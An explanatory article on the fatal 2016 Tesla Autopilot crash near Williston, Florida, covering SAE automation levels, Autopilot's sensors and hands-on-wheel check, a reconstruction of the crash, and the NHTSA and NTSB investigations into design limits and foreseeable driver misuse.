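# The 2016 fatal Tesla Autopilot crash and its effect on safety research for automated vehicles

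## Driver assistance and car safety rules before the crash

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under a truck trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's name for two functions that control the car's speed and keep it in its lane. The crash matters to safety research because no part of the car had failed. Its automation could not recognise a truck crossing its path, and the methods car makers then used to show that a car was safe dealt mostly with part failures.

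### The levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, defined by SAE International, a professional body that writes technical standards for the vehicle industry. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021). The levels are based on the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and reacting to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Each level describes how a human and a machine divide that task.

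| Level | Name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Either steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road at all times, ready to take over at once |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Does the whole task, including watching the road, in certain conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
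| 4 | High automation | Does the whole task in certain conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop unaided | Need not take over |
| 5 | Full automation | Does the whole task wherever a human could drive | Need not drive at all |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, adopted this scheme of automation levels four months after the crash. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) draws its main dividing line between Levels 2 and 3, based on who monitors the road. A Level 2 driver has to notice trouble and take control immediately, "with or without warning from the system". At Level 3, the system monitors the road. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* specifies that a Level 3 system that reaches its limits asks the human to take over and can keep driving for at least several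 seconds in the meantime. At 70 mph, a Level 2 driver who looks away for five seconds travels about 500 feet without watching the road.

Drivers can find it hard to tell a Level 2 car from a Level 3 car. On a quiet highway, a Level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate for many minutes without help, much as a Level 3 car would. NHTSA told makers to assume that ordinary users might not understand the difference, and to guard against complacency, in which people trust automation too much and stop supervising it. The levels do not prevent this, because they describe the role that the design assigns to the human, not what the human does. A car therefore still counts as Level 2 when nobody is supervising it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while cruise control is on but still has the role of driver.

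These definitions were also very new. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, noted in its crash report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), that SAE's first edition of January 2014 defined only the three highest levels in detail. SAE published detailed definitions of all six on 30 September 2016. Tesla put Autopilot on the road between those two dates.

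### What Autopilot did when Tesla released it

From October 2014, Tesla built the Model S with a forward radar, a forward-looking camera, twelve ultrasonic sensors that reached 16 feet around the car, and electronically controlled brakes, according to GPS World's *Tesla Rolls Out Autopilot*. The Autopilot software that used this hardware came a year later, on 14 October 2015, when Tesla sent version 7.0 over the air to as many as 60,000 Model S owners, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here* (2015).

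The two Autopilot functions relevant to the crash were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the speed the driver had chosen. When it detected a slower vehicle ahead, it braked, at up to half the acceleration of gravity, and followed at a set distance until the lane was clear. Autosteer, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla Motors goes 'no hands’ with autopilot software* (2015) lists among the additions in version 7.0, kept the car within its lane. It worked only when the cruise control was on and the system could detect lane markings. The car was at SAE Level 1 with cruise control alone and at Level 2 with Autosteer as well. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) classifies Autopilot as a driver support feature and not an automated driving system, a term SAE keeps for Levels 3 to 5.

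Two other functions ran in the background whether or not Autopilot was on. Forward collision warning showed a red car on the instrument panel and sounded a chime when it predicted a crash. Automatic emergency braking applied the brakes when it determined that a frontal collision was unavoidable, mainly to make the impact less severe, though it could sometimes prevent the collision. SAE leaves both outside its automation levels because they act only briefly.

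NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the agency's inquiry into the crash, explains that the radar and camera had to agree on a danger before the car would brake by itself. The camera's processor classified what it saw using a large collection of images of the rear ends of vehicles, and the radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. Both sensors suited the most common use of automatic braking, which is to stop a car from running into the one in front.

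Tesla limited the use of Autopilot with what the NTSB calls hard and soft constraints. The car enforced the hard constraints. The driver had to wear a seat belt, and the system capped the cruising speed at 45 mph where it could not detect the speed limit. It also treated small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was attentive. If it detected none for long enough, it showed a message, then sounded a chime and a louder chime, and finally slowed the car to a stop in its lane. The soft constraints were instructions to the driver. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, "with a fully attentive driver", and that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. The software did not prevent drivers from switching it on elsewhere if the road had lane markings.

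Tesla's public message at the launch was mixed. Its blog, as quoted by GPS World, called Autopilot a relief from "the most tedious and potentially dangerous aspects of road travel" and compared it with the systems airline pilots use, but said the driver remained responsible for the car. Chief executive Elon Musk told reporters to regard the software as a beta release and advised drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Within days, drivers were posting videos of near misses. Tesla now states that its Autopilot features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

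### Design conditions, verification and validation

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designs it for, including road types, places, speeds, weather and light. In an NTSB example that resembles the crash, an automatic steering system cannot detect traffic crossing its path. Its maker can set the domain as limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps and where nothing crosses, and can then program the car so that the system cannot be switched on anywhere else. Tesla had stated this limit in its manual but had not programmed its cars to enforce it.

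Whether Level 2 systems needed a domain this strict was debatable in 2016. NHTSA asked makers to define and document one for Levels 3 to 5. For Level 2 it referred more loosely to an "intended" domain, reasoning that the driver is part of such a system and that the car may not be able to confine its own use completely. It still urged makers to limit use outside that domain where they could. The NTSB disagreed a year later, arguing that because Level 2 systems have more limitations than the higher levels, makers have at least as much reason to restrict them to the conditions they can handle.

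Once a maker has decided what a system should do and where, it has to check the result in two ways. The first is verification, which means checking that the system meets its written specification. Since model year 2010, NHTSA's consumer ratings have included tests of forward collision warning in three situations: the car ahead has stopped, is moving more slowly, or is braking. If a maker's specification requires a timely warning in those situations, engineers can verify it by driving the car towards a dummy vehicle on a track, timing the warning and comparing it with the specified figure, so the test can end in a clear pass.

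Validation checks whether a system built to its specification is safe and fit for use in the real world. A car could pass every test against its specification and still give no warning of a truck crossing the road, because nobody wrote crossing trucks into the specification. The specification might also assume that drivers are watching the road when many are not. More testing against the specification will not reveal either problem, so engineers need evidence from crash records, long periods of ordinary driving and studies of how people use the car. NHTSA advised makers of automated vehicles to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and let them choose the mix.

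Safety assurance is the wider work of using evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. For an automatic braking system, it would include a list of the ways the system could hurt someone, by failing to brake or by braking hard for no reason in fast traffic. It would also include the measures against each, the results of verification and validation, reports from cars already sold, and a reasoned judgement that all this is enough. That judgement is the hardest part, because passing many tests does not by itself show that they were the right tests.

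### How a car maker showed safety in 2016

In the United States, a carmaker did not need government approval before selling a new model. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set requirements for particular parts and for performance, and carmakers certify that their own vehicles comply. The states license drivers, register vehicles and make traffic law. NHTSA acknowledged that no specific federal rule barred the sale of a self-driving vehicle if it met the existing standards and had a conventional design.

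Safety standards tend to come long after the technology. Manufacturers developed electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep a skidding car on course, in the late 1980s and began to sell it in the 1990s, but NHTSA required it on all new light vehicles only from September 2011. In 2016 no federal standard covered automatic steering or automatic emergency braking, so a car with Autopilot had to meet the same federal standards as a car without it. That March, twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic braking to nearly all new cars by September 2022. The commitment was voluntary, and NHTSA and its partner in the agreement, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, predicted benefits only in rear-end crashes.

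NHTSA can also investigate a vehicle already on sale, demand documents from its maker, and order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers the part. In a draft bulletin of 1 April 2016, five weeks before the crash, NHTSA (2016) explained how it would apply this power to new technology. Software counts as vehicle equipment, so faulty software can be a defect. The agency can show a defect without finding the engineering cause if there are a significant number of failures in normal operation. If it knows the cause of a software problem, it need not wait for a failure. Any failures used as evidence must be attributable to the vehicle, not to the driver or the road.

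Despite this last condition, American courts also count failures that result from "predictable abuse". In a 1975 case against General Motors, the judges held that the law protects the lackadaisical owner as well as the careful one. NHTSA (2016) published the final version of the bulletin on 23 September, and later cited it for the principle that makers must design for inattentive drivers. Investigators looking for a defect could therefore properly consider how predictable drivers' misuse of Autopilot was and whether Tesla had done enough about it.

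Apart from federal standards and the threat of a recall, carmakers relied on industry practice. For electronics, the main reference was ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2011 and which is voluntary in the United States. It covers functional safety, meaning safety from hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers begin by listing the hazards a malfunction could cause and rate each one on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could control the outcome. Together, the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing.

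For example, power steering that turns the wheel by itself at highway speed is rated D because the injuries could be fatal, cars spend much of their time at such speeds, and few drivers could correct the swerve. If most drivers could hold the car in its lane, the rating would drop to C. The engineers then work out how to prevent the fault or make it harmless, for instance by adding a second sensor to check the first and a circuit that cuts the motor when the two disagree. The method suits its purpose, but its ratings assume a driver who is fit to drive and paying attention, which is less likely to hold in a car that steers itself.

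### Hazards without a fault

The method does little to address cases where a car's sensors and computer work properly but it does not brake for a crossing truck because its makers built it to recognise other situations. In the automation definitions that iTeh Standards publishes, "system failure" likewise does not cover a temporary lapse by a Level 1 or 2 feature that comes from "inherent design limitations".

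The industry knew well before 2016 that automatic braking could not reliably detect crossing vehicles in time. Between 2007 and 2011, a research partnership of car makers, sponsored by NHTSA, developed test methods for automatic braking and tried them on prototype systems. It validated the tests for rear-end crashes, but a vehicle coming from the side was in the sensors' view so briefly that the systems recognised it very late or not at all. The researchers doubted that this would be solved soon, partly because a system sensitive enough to brake for crossing traffic might also brake when there was no danger. After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen car makers whether this had changed, and none reported that any of its braking systems up to model year 2016 was designed for crossing-path collisions.

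The car could therefore pass all the existing checks. It complied with every federal standard that applied to it, there was no fault for a functional safety analysis to examine, and NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect or any incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed". Recall law came closest to addressing the problem because it covers predictable abuse, but it applies to cars that the public is already driving. Nobody had to show beforehand that the design was adequate for the roads and drivers it would meet. Engineers later wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards caused by inadequate design rather than by a fault.

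The NTSB is independent of NHTSA and its parent, the Department of Transportation. Its investigators determine the facts and probable cause of a crash, not whether a product is legally defective, and the cause may include a design that worked as planned. They do not assign blame, and by law their reports cannot be used in civil suits for damages. The board can recommend changes but cannot order a recall, write a rule or fine anyone. In 2013, after a truck hit a school bus in New Jersey, it urged NHTSA to require radios in all new highway vehicles so that they could warn one another of a collision. By early 2017 NHTSA had only proposed a rule, which left out heavy trucks.

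## The crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016

### The drive from Cedar Key

The driver, Joshua Brown, was a 40-year-old technology executive from Ohio and a former Navy SEAL (WFAE, 2016). He had bought his Model S new in August 2015. From April 2016 the car ran version 7.1 of Tesla's software, the latest release at the time of the crash, according to *Special Crash Investigations Program* (Herrera, 2018), an NHTSA staff presentation. A month before he died, Brown credited Autopilot with saving him in a near miss that he had caught on video (Electrek, *A fatal Tesla Autopilot accident prompts an evaluation by NHTSA*).

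On Saturday 7 May Brown finished a job in Cedar Key, on Florida's Gulf coast, and set off for another in North Carolina. The car kept a running log of its speed, steering, pedals and Autopilot status on a memory card, and the NTSB used this log to reconstruct the drive. The investigators relied on Tesla to decode the log because nobody else had the software.

| Time | Before impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
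| 3:55:23 pm | 41 minutes | The trip begins |
| About 4:19 pm | 17 minutes | The car slows to a stop or near stop |
| About 4:30 pm | 6.4 minutes | It slows almost to a stop again, in the town of Bronson, and Brown takes manual control |
| About 4:30 pm | 6.2 minutes | He switches Autopilot back on, for the third time on the trip |
| About 4:31 pm | 5 minutes | The divided highway begins, and he sets the cruise speed to 65 mph |
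| 4:34:21 pm | 1 minute 51 seconds | He raises the cruise speed to 74 mph, his last recorded action |
| 4:36:12.7 pm | 0 | The car hits the trailer |

The car was travelling at 74 mph on a road with a 65 mph speed limit. Brown neither braked nor steered before the impact. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the sun was high and behind him.

The truck was coming the other way, pulling a 53-foot refrigerated trailer loaded with produce, and turned left across Brown's side of the road towards a local street. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), its driver first told investigators that he had not seen the Tesla. In a second interview, he said that he had stopped in the gap in the median, seen nothing coming and begun his turn. He said that the Tesla then came over a rise in the road, and he judged that he had time to finish. A motorist behind him could not tell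 whether the truck had stopped. Data from the truck's engine computer might have shown whether it had, but the data became unavailable because somebody moved the truck the next day. The Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for failing to yield.

The car went under the middle of the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed Brown. The car then continued for about 910 feet, through two fences and into a utility pole. The airbags inflated only when it hit the pole, 8.4 seconds after the first impact, most likely because passing under the trailer had barely slowed the car.

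Nobody has established what Brown was doing in the last two minutes. Press reports said that he was watching a film on a portable DVD player. NHTSA's investigators found no player or discs, though the car contained a laptop and an adjustable laptop mount at the front passenger seat, and they concluded that the question could not be answered. They refuted another motorist's claim that the Tesla had overtaken her while she was driving at 85 mph, because the car's log showed a steady 74 mph.

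### How the car checked for a driver

The weight of a hand resting on the steering wheel was enough to pass Autopilot's check for an attentive driver. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the report that closed the agency's defect inquiry, using the turn signal or the cruise-speed stalk also passed the check.

In version 7.1, a driver travelling above 45 mph could keep both hands off the wheel for between one and five minutes before the first warning, a message on the instrument panel. At 74 mph, a car covers between 1.2 and 6.2 miles in that time. The wait was longer when the car was following another vehicle. At 45 mph or below there was no warning, except on sharp enough curves. If the driver ignored the message, a chime sounded after 15 seconds and a louder one 10 seconds later, and the car began to slow 5 seconds after that. Touching the wheel at any stage cancelled the sequence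 and restarted the timing, and a driver could do this any number of times.

Brown had to do little to satisfy the check. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times in that period, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the time. The longest gap was nearly six minutes. The message appeared seven times and was followed by the first chime on six of them. After each chime, the car detected his hands for between one and three seconds, according to Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017), and then the wait began again. The louder chime never sounded.

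By the software's standards, Brown was responding to his warnings. The check showed that someone in the driver's seat could still react to a chime, but not where he was looking. The log contains no sign that he ignored a warning just before the crash. His last action, on the cruise control, came 111 seconds before impact, and version 7.1 could allow a longer interval than that without a warning.

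### Which roads the car accepted

Most of the trip was on State Road 24, which has one lane each way and no central divider. The car's software classed the road as "non-preferred" for Autopilot, but this only capped the car's speed at 5 mph above the 60 mph limit. Brown had set the cruise control to 70 mph for almost 29 minutes on that road, so the cap would have held him to 65.

US Highway 27A, where the crash happened, has two lanes each way and a wide median. The software classed it as a "preferred" road, on which Autopilot would go up to 90 mph. But US-27A has junctions and private driveways, so it is not a limited-access road. A reasonable driver could still take the manual's "highways and limited-access roads" to include it. Elsewhere, the manual specified highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps", which excludes it.

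Tesla had most of what it needed to enforce its own advice about where to use Autopilot. The car combined satellite positioning, commercial map data and camera readings of speed signs to determine what kind of road it was on. It used this information to set a maximum speed, but not to block Autopilot.

### Why the car did not brake

The log indicates that the cruise control, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were all enabled, but none responded to the truck. The log contains no sign that the car detected the truck as either a moving vehicle or a stationary object.

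The single one-megapixel monochrome camera at the top of the windscreen fed a chip made by Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology. The chip relied on images of vehicles seen from behind, so NHTSA concluded that it would not have classified the side of a trailer as a true target.

The radar sat behind the front grille and could detect objects up to 525 feet away in ideal conditions. This type of radar measures an object's distance and how fast the gap is closing. A truck crossing at right angles barely moves towards or away from the car, so the gap closes at the car's own speed, as it does for a bridge or a road sign. A car that braked for every such echo would stop for overhead signs. After the crash, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that the radar tuned out objects of that kind to avoid false braking, Good Morning America reported. According to The Jordan Times, the tweet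 later disappeared.

The camera and radar had to agree before the system could brake. The camera had not classified the trailer as a vehicle, so the system could not have braked even if the radar had registered an echo from it.

With cruise control on, the Tesla could also brake for an object it could not classify, provided that both camera and radar detected it in the car's path. That should in principle have covered a trailer, but it failed too. The reason is harder to establish because the car saved camera images only from the seconds around a collision warning or an emergency braking event, and neither occurred on this trip. Investigators recovered some pictures, but they came from an earlier, unrelated incident. The explanation of why the car missed the truck therefore rests on how the engineers had designed the sensors, because no recording exists of what the sensors detected.

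### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

The road rises and then falls towards the junction, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could see each other from 1,132 feet away. At 74 mph, or 108.5 feet per second, a car covers that distance in 10.4 seconds.

Assuming an alert driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity (0.7 g), which is firm braking on a dry road, the car travels 163 feet during the reaction time and 261 feet while braking. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. The total of 424 feet is well under half of the 1,132 feet available. A slow driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and brakes at only 0.35 g needs 794 feet, which is still less than the available distance.

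This comparison is too generous, because the truck was not across the road for all of those 10.4 seconds. Herrera estimates that the truck had travelled about 72 feet into its turn when the car hit it, and the point of impact was about 45 feet behind the truck's front bumper. If the truck started from rest and accelerated gently, at 0.1 g, it began to move 6.7 seconds before the impact and its front bumper reached the car's path only 2.6 seconds before. The table compares these estimates with the results of a visibility study that NHTSA's investigators did at the site with similar vehicles.

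| Distance from the point of impact | Time at 74 mph | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,417 feet | 13.1 seconds | The top of the truck comes into view |
| 1,132 feet | 10.4 seconds | Calculated limit of sight between the drivers |
| 961 feet | 8.9 seconds | The whole truck is in view |
| About 730 feet | 6.7 seconds | The truck begins its turn (estimate) |
| 424 feet | 3.9 seconds | Last point at which an alert driver can react and still stop |
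| About 280 feet | 2.6 seconds | The truck's nose reaches the car's path (estimate) |

On these figures, a driver who was watching the road and reacted when the truck moved would have stopped with about 300 feet to spare. The slow driver would not quite have stopped, but would have reached the junction about two seconds later than Brown did, after the end of the trailer had left the lane. A driver who waited until the truck was in front of him would have been too late to avoid the crash.

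Whether an alert driver could have avoided the crash depends on whether the truck driver stopped before turning, as he claimed. If he rolled through the turn at a steady 15 mph, he began it only 3.3 seconds before the impact, when the Tesla was 355 feet away. An alert driver who reacted at that moment would still have hit the trailer, at about 38 mph. But that driver would already have seen a large truck slowing in the turning lane for several seconds, and many drivers would have slowed down. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had enough time to prevent the crash.

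By the same estimates, full braking from 74 mph takes 261 feet even with no reaction time. A system that identified the truck only as it entered the lane, about 280 feet away, would have had to brake almost instantly to stop in time.

### How the crash became public

The public learned of the crash on 30 June 2016, nearly eight weeks after it happened. Tesla said it had informed NHTSA immediately. On 21 June the agency assigned a special investigation team, which inspected the car and the site over the next two days. On 28 June NHTSA opened a formal evaluation covering an estimated 25,000 cars, according to its *ODI Resume* (2016). The NTSB learned of the crash from that evaluation and sent its own team on 13 July.

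Tesla responded on 30 June with a blog post entitled "A Tragic Loss", which Electrek reproduced in full. The company said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". It called the circumstances extremely rare and the death the first known in just over 130 million miles of driving on Autopilot. Many news outlets went further than "first known", with headlines such as DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016), although a Level 2 car does not drive itself.

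### Tesla and Mobileye disagree

Within days, Mobileye spokesman Dan Galves gave a different explanation. He said that automatic braking systems of the time were designed for rear-end collisions, not for vehicles crossing from the side, and that Mobileye's products would begin to detect vehicles turning across a car's path in 2018. Tesla replied that Autopilot was its own design and combined many components. It said that since January 2016 the car had been able to brake for anything that interrupted the surface of the road ahead, if the radar signal was consistent. In this case, Tesla said, the trailer's high white side and a radar signal much like that of an overhead sign had prevented braking. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* prints both statements.

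Tesla was less certain in private. Four weeks later, its staff told aides to a US Senate committee that they were still trying to understand the "system failure", according to Fortune's *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016). CBS News (2016) described their two theories. Either the camera and radar had both failed to detect the truck, or the camera had failed to detect it and the software had dismissed the radar signal as false, perhaps from a sign or an overpass.

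In all of these accounts, the camera did not identify the trailer and the radar did not make up for it. The accounts differ on whether this was bad luck or a limit of the design. If the white paint and bright sky were to blame, the car might have braked for a dark trailer on a dull day. If the camera's classifier had never learned to recognise the sides of vehicles, the colour hardly mattered. The official findings favour the second explanation, and so do NHTSA's track tests, in which a Tesla did not respond effectively to crossing targets.

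Tesla's explanation may partly hold for the second route to braking, which handles unclassified objects. Contrast could well have mattered there, and a trailer that rides high may leave enough road visible beneath it to look like a clear path. The blog post is weakest on why Brown did not react. The trailer's colour does little to explain this, because the witness behind the truck reported no glare and the visibility study found a clear view of the truck from hundreds of feet away.

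In late July Mobileye announced that it would stop supplying Tesla after the current generation of its chip. In September the two companies publicly disputed the reason. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's co-founder, said that Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety" with what was only a driver-assistance system. According to Digital Trends' *It’s not me, it’s you*, Tesla claimed that Mobileye had tried to change the terms of their deal after learning that Tesla planned to make its own components. The accounts may both be true, and each suited the company that gave it. As a result of the split, Tesla developed its own vision software for the cars it built from October 2016.

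### Firmware 8

Tesla changed the existing cars as well. In mid-July Musk wrote that the company was working on using the radar "decoupled from camera" (Fortune, 2016). This would remove the need for camera confirmation, which had kept the brakes off at Williston but also guarded against false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a piece of rubbish on the road can injure its occupants, and Tesla named such false positives as one of its biggest challenges, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Boosts Radar to Improve Autopilot* (2016).

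Tesla responded with what it called fleet learning. Its cars would record places where the radar detected a stationary object and drivers passed safely, so that the software could learn to ignore that sign or bridge. Musk told reporters that the radar would now be able to detect "anything metallic or dense" and that such objects could trigger braking (Fortune, 2016). Tesla released the software, version 8, to its whole fleet on 23 September 2016.

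Version 8 also tightened the hands-on check. The NTSB's report gives the new timings in two places, which differ slightly. According to its main text, a driver above 45 mph on a preferred road got the first warning after three minutes when following another vehicle and after two minutes otherwise. An appendix gives three minutes for such roads. After three warnings, the driver lost Autosteer for an hour or until restarting the car in one account, and for the rest of the trip in the other.

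The lockout would probably have affected Brown, who received seven warnings, six of which escalated to a chime. Under the new rule, he would have lost Autosteer well before Williston unless he had changed his habits. The shorter interval would have made less difference. With an empty road ahead, version 8 warned drivers after two minutes without detecting hands on the wheel, and Brown last touched the controls 111 seconds before the crash. The update also did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic.

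### An earlier death in China

The Williston crash may not have been the first fatal crash with Autopilot on. On 20 January 2016, Gao Yaning, aged 23, died when his Model S ran into a road-sweeping truck on an expressway near Handan, in Hebei, China. The crash received little attention abroad until September, when the state broadcaster CCTV reported it and the lawsuit that Gao's father had brought. Tesla said the damage had prevented the car from transmitting its log, so the company could not tell whether Autopilot had been on. Chinese media reported in 2018 that Tesla had accepted that Autopilot was on, following an examination of the car's data for the court case.

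If those reports are right, Tesla's "first known fatality" was accurate only as a statement of what the company knew in June 2016. In the Handan crash, the sweeper was ahead of the car, while the truck at Williston was crossing the car's path. The Handan crash was therefore much closer to the situation for which car makers designed automatic braking, and a classifier that recognized only the backs of vehicles cannot by itself explain it. No public reconstruction of the Handan crash is as detailed as the NTSB's work on Williston.

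## The two federal investigations

NHTSA and the NTSB examined the same car log and the same stretch of road but reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. NHTSA, which can order recalls, investigated whether Tesla's cars had a safety defect and reported in January 2017 that it had found none. In September 2017 the NTSB, which investigates the causes of crashes and can only make recommendations, attributed the crash partly to the design of Autopilot.

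### What NHTSA set out to examine

NHTSA opened its inquiry, PE16-007, on 28 June 2016, saying that the crash called for an examination of "any driving aids in use". PE stands for preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. If the evidence warrants it, the agency moves on to a longer engineering analysis and can eventually order a recall.

NHTSA's first demand for documents, a letter to Tesla dated 8 July, focused mainly on collision warning and automatic braking. NHTSA (2016) defined the "alleged defect" as crashes that reportedly happened because one of these systems "did not occur when expected". The agency asked how the camera and radar classified a crossing vehicle, how the software filtered out false alarms, and whether any Tesla had ever braked for crossing traffic. It also requested a reconstruction of the last two seconds before impact in steps of a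 hundredth of a second. If Tesla did not answer fully, it risked penalties of up to $21,000 a day, to a maximum of $105 million. Only two of the data items NHTSA requested for each car dealt with drivers' attention: how many hands-on-wheel warnings the car had recorded, and how many of those had led to reduced power.

NHTSA could easily explain why the car's automatic brakes had not prevented the crash, since no maker had designed such brakes for crossing traffic. It widened the inquiry to cover how drivers interacted with Autopilot, other crashes, and the changes Tesla had made since the Williston crash. It also sent Tesla a special order, a formal demand for answers under federal vehicle safety law, about how drivers might misuse the system.

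### Track tests and crash records

Shortly after the crash, NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. Each car approached a vehicle ahead that was stopped, moving more slowly, or braking. The engineers ran these tests with a human driving, with adaptive cruise control on, and with cruise control and lane centring on together. Both cars avoided a collision in most of the tests, and cruise control generally braked hard enough that emergency braking was not needed. The engineers then used a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed the car's path or turned left in front of it, and neither car responded effectively.

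The Mercedes result and the survey of a dozen carmakers both suggested that the Williston failure was not peculiar to Tesla. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's automatic braking was in line with the best the industry offered up to model year 2016. But the Mercedes comparison covered only one rival car, and NHTSA reported neither the speeds nor the number of runs.

NHTSA also used subpoenas to obtain Tesla's logs and camera images from crashes in which airbags inflated while Autopilot was on, or within 15 seconds of it switching off. A little over half of these crashes happened on highways. Typically another car cut into the lane, the car ahead swerved away to reveal something slower, or traffic changed suddenly. In some cases another vehicle hit the Tesla with almost no warning. Other crashes happened in city traffic, on ramps, in construction zones, in heavy rain or at junctions, which NHTSA considered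 unsuitable for such a system. Many involved excessive speed, distraction or "mode confusion", in which a driver is wrong about whether the automation is on. NHTSA judged the cases of mode confusion to be isolated events with different causes.

Most of these crashes gave the driver and the system less than three seconds to notice the danger and react. In Brown's crash, NHTSA estimated from its reconstruction that the truck was in view for at least seven seconds. The agency compared this with a General Motors study (Salinger, 2012) of how long drivers looked away from the road while a car controlled its own speed, or both its speed and steering. Most glances lasted three seconds or less. NHTSA concluded that distractions of more than seven seconds were "uncommon, but foreseeable", and "foreseeable" has a specific meaning in recall law.

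### Foreseeable misuse in recall law

The idea comes from a dispute over truck wheels. General Motors had fitted a type of three-piece wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks of model years 1960 to 1965, and owners reported 436 failures in sworn statements. GM replied that owners had loaded the trucks beyond the weight limits in the manual, often with camper bodies. It argued that a part could be defective only if it failed when owners followed the specifications. The trial judge held that a large number of failures was enough to show a defect, whatever their cause. The D.C. Circuit appeals court rejected both positions in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975).

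The D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. Normal operation includes "ordinary abuse", which the maker could reasonably foresee, but not "gross abuse", which it could not. The judges' example of gross abuse was a wheel that collapses under four times its specified load. But some overloading was to be expected, and GM's own lawyer had said that everybody knew it happened. Once the government has shown a significant number of failures that age and wear do not explain, the maker must prove that the misuse was unforeseeable. The court ruled that GM's 1969 letters warning owners about overloading were no defence, partly because they did not admit to any defect. It sent the case back to the trial court because some of the trucks had been so overloaded that GM might still be able to prove gross abuse.

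NHTSA applied this reasoning to driver assistance while the Tesla inquiry was under way. In its September 2016 bulletin, the agency wrote that a semi-autonomous system "may also be an unreasonable risk to safety" if it lets the driver give up control without adequately allowing for foreseeable moments when an inattentive driver must take it back. The number of failures need not be large. Regulators consider how the failure rate compares with that of similar parts, how important the part is and how severe the harm would be. If the hazard is grave enough, even a very small number of expected injuries can justify a recall. Regulators also consider cost, because Congress wanted a "commonsense" balance between safety and expense.

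In the Tesla case, the manual's instruction to keep hands on the wheel corresponds to GM's weight limit, and driving with hands off corresponds to overloading. Tesla could not rely on the manual alone if it could foresee that drivers would ignore it. The comparison is less exact for counting failures, because a broken wheel is plainly a failure, but a car that keeps its speed and lane while nobody watches the road is doing what its engineers intended.

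### How NHTSA arrived at "no defect"

NHTSA closed the inquiry on 19 January 2017. Its reasoning can be set out in six steps:

1. Braking for a crossing truck was outside the expected abilities of Tesla's system, as of its rivals', so the lack of braking at Williston was not a malfunction.
2. Autopilot needed the driver's full attention at all times. Tesla told drivers so in the manual, in a user agreement, and in a message that appeared whenever they switched on Autosteer.
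3. Some drivers would stop paying attention anyway. Tesla could foresee this, so it had a duty to design for it.
4. Tesla had done so. Its engineers had considered drivers who mistook the mode, used Autopilot on unsuitable roads, stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. They had tested countermeasures and built them in, and version 8 had since added the lockout for drivers who ignored warnings.
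5. The other crashes showed no pattern that pointed to a design fault, and by NHTSA's calculation the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by almost 40 per cent after Autosteer was installed.
6. NHTSA had therefore identified no "safety-related defect trend", and further examination did not appear to be warranted.

NHTSA stated that closing the case "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists", and it kept the right to act later. The agency had decided not to go beyond a preliminary evaluation, which is a weaker conclusion than declaring Autopilot safe.

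That the brakes worked as designed does little to answer the legal question. GM had similarly argued that a product is sound if it performs within its specification, and the court rejected this. NHTSA acknowledged in its own bulletin that a design can itself be defective. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, that Tesla had dealt with foreseeable misuse.

NHTSA described what Tesla's engineers had considered and done, but reported no test of whether the steering-wheel check kept drivers watching the road. Its guidance for Level 2 systems listed four things for designers to consider: explaining the system's limits, monitoring the driver, preventing mode confusion, and restricting use on unsuitable roads. NHTSA noted without criticism that Autosteer worked on any type of road and that drivers chose where to use it. It treated concerns about the name "Autopilot" as outside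 the scope of the investigation. It worded its conclusion on misuse cautiously, beginning with "It appears", and called driver misuse an emerging issue that it would continue to monitor.

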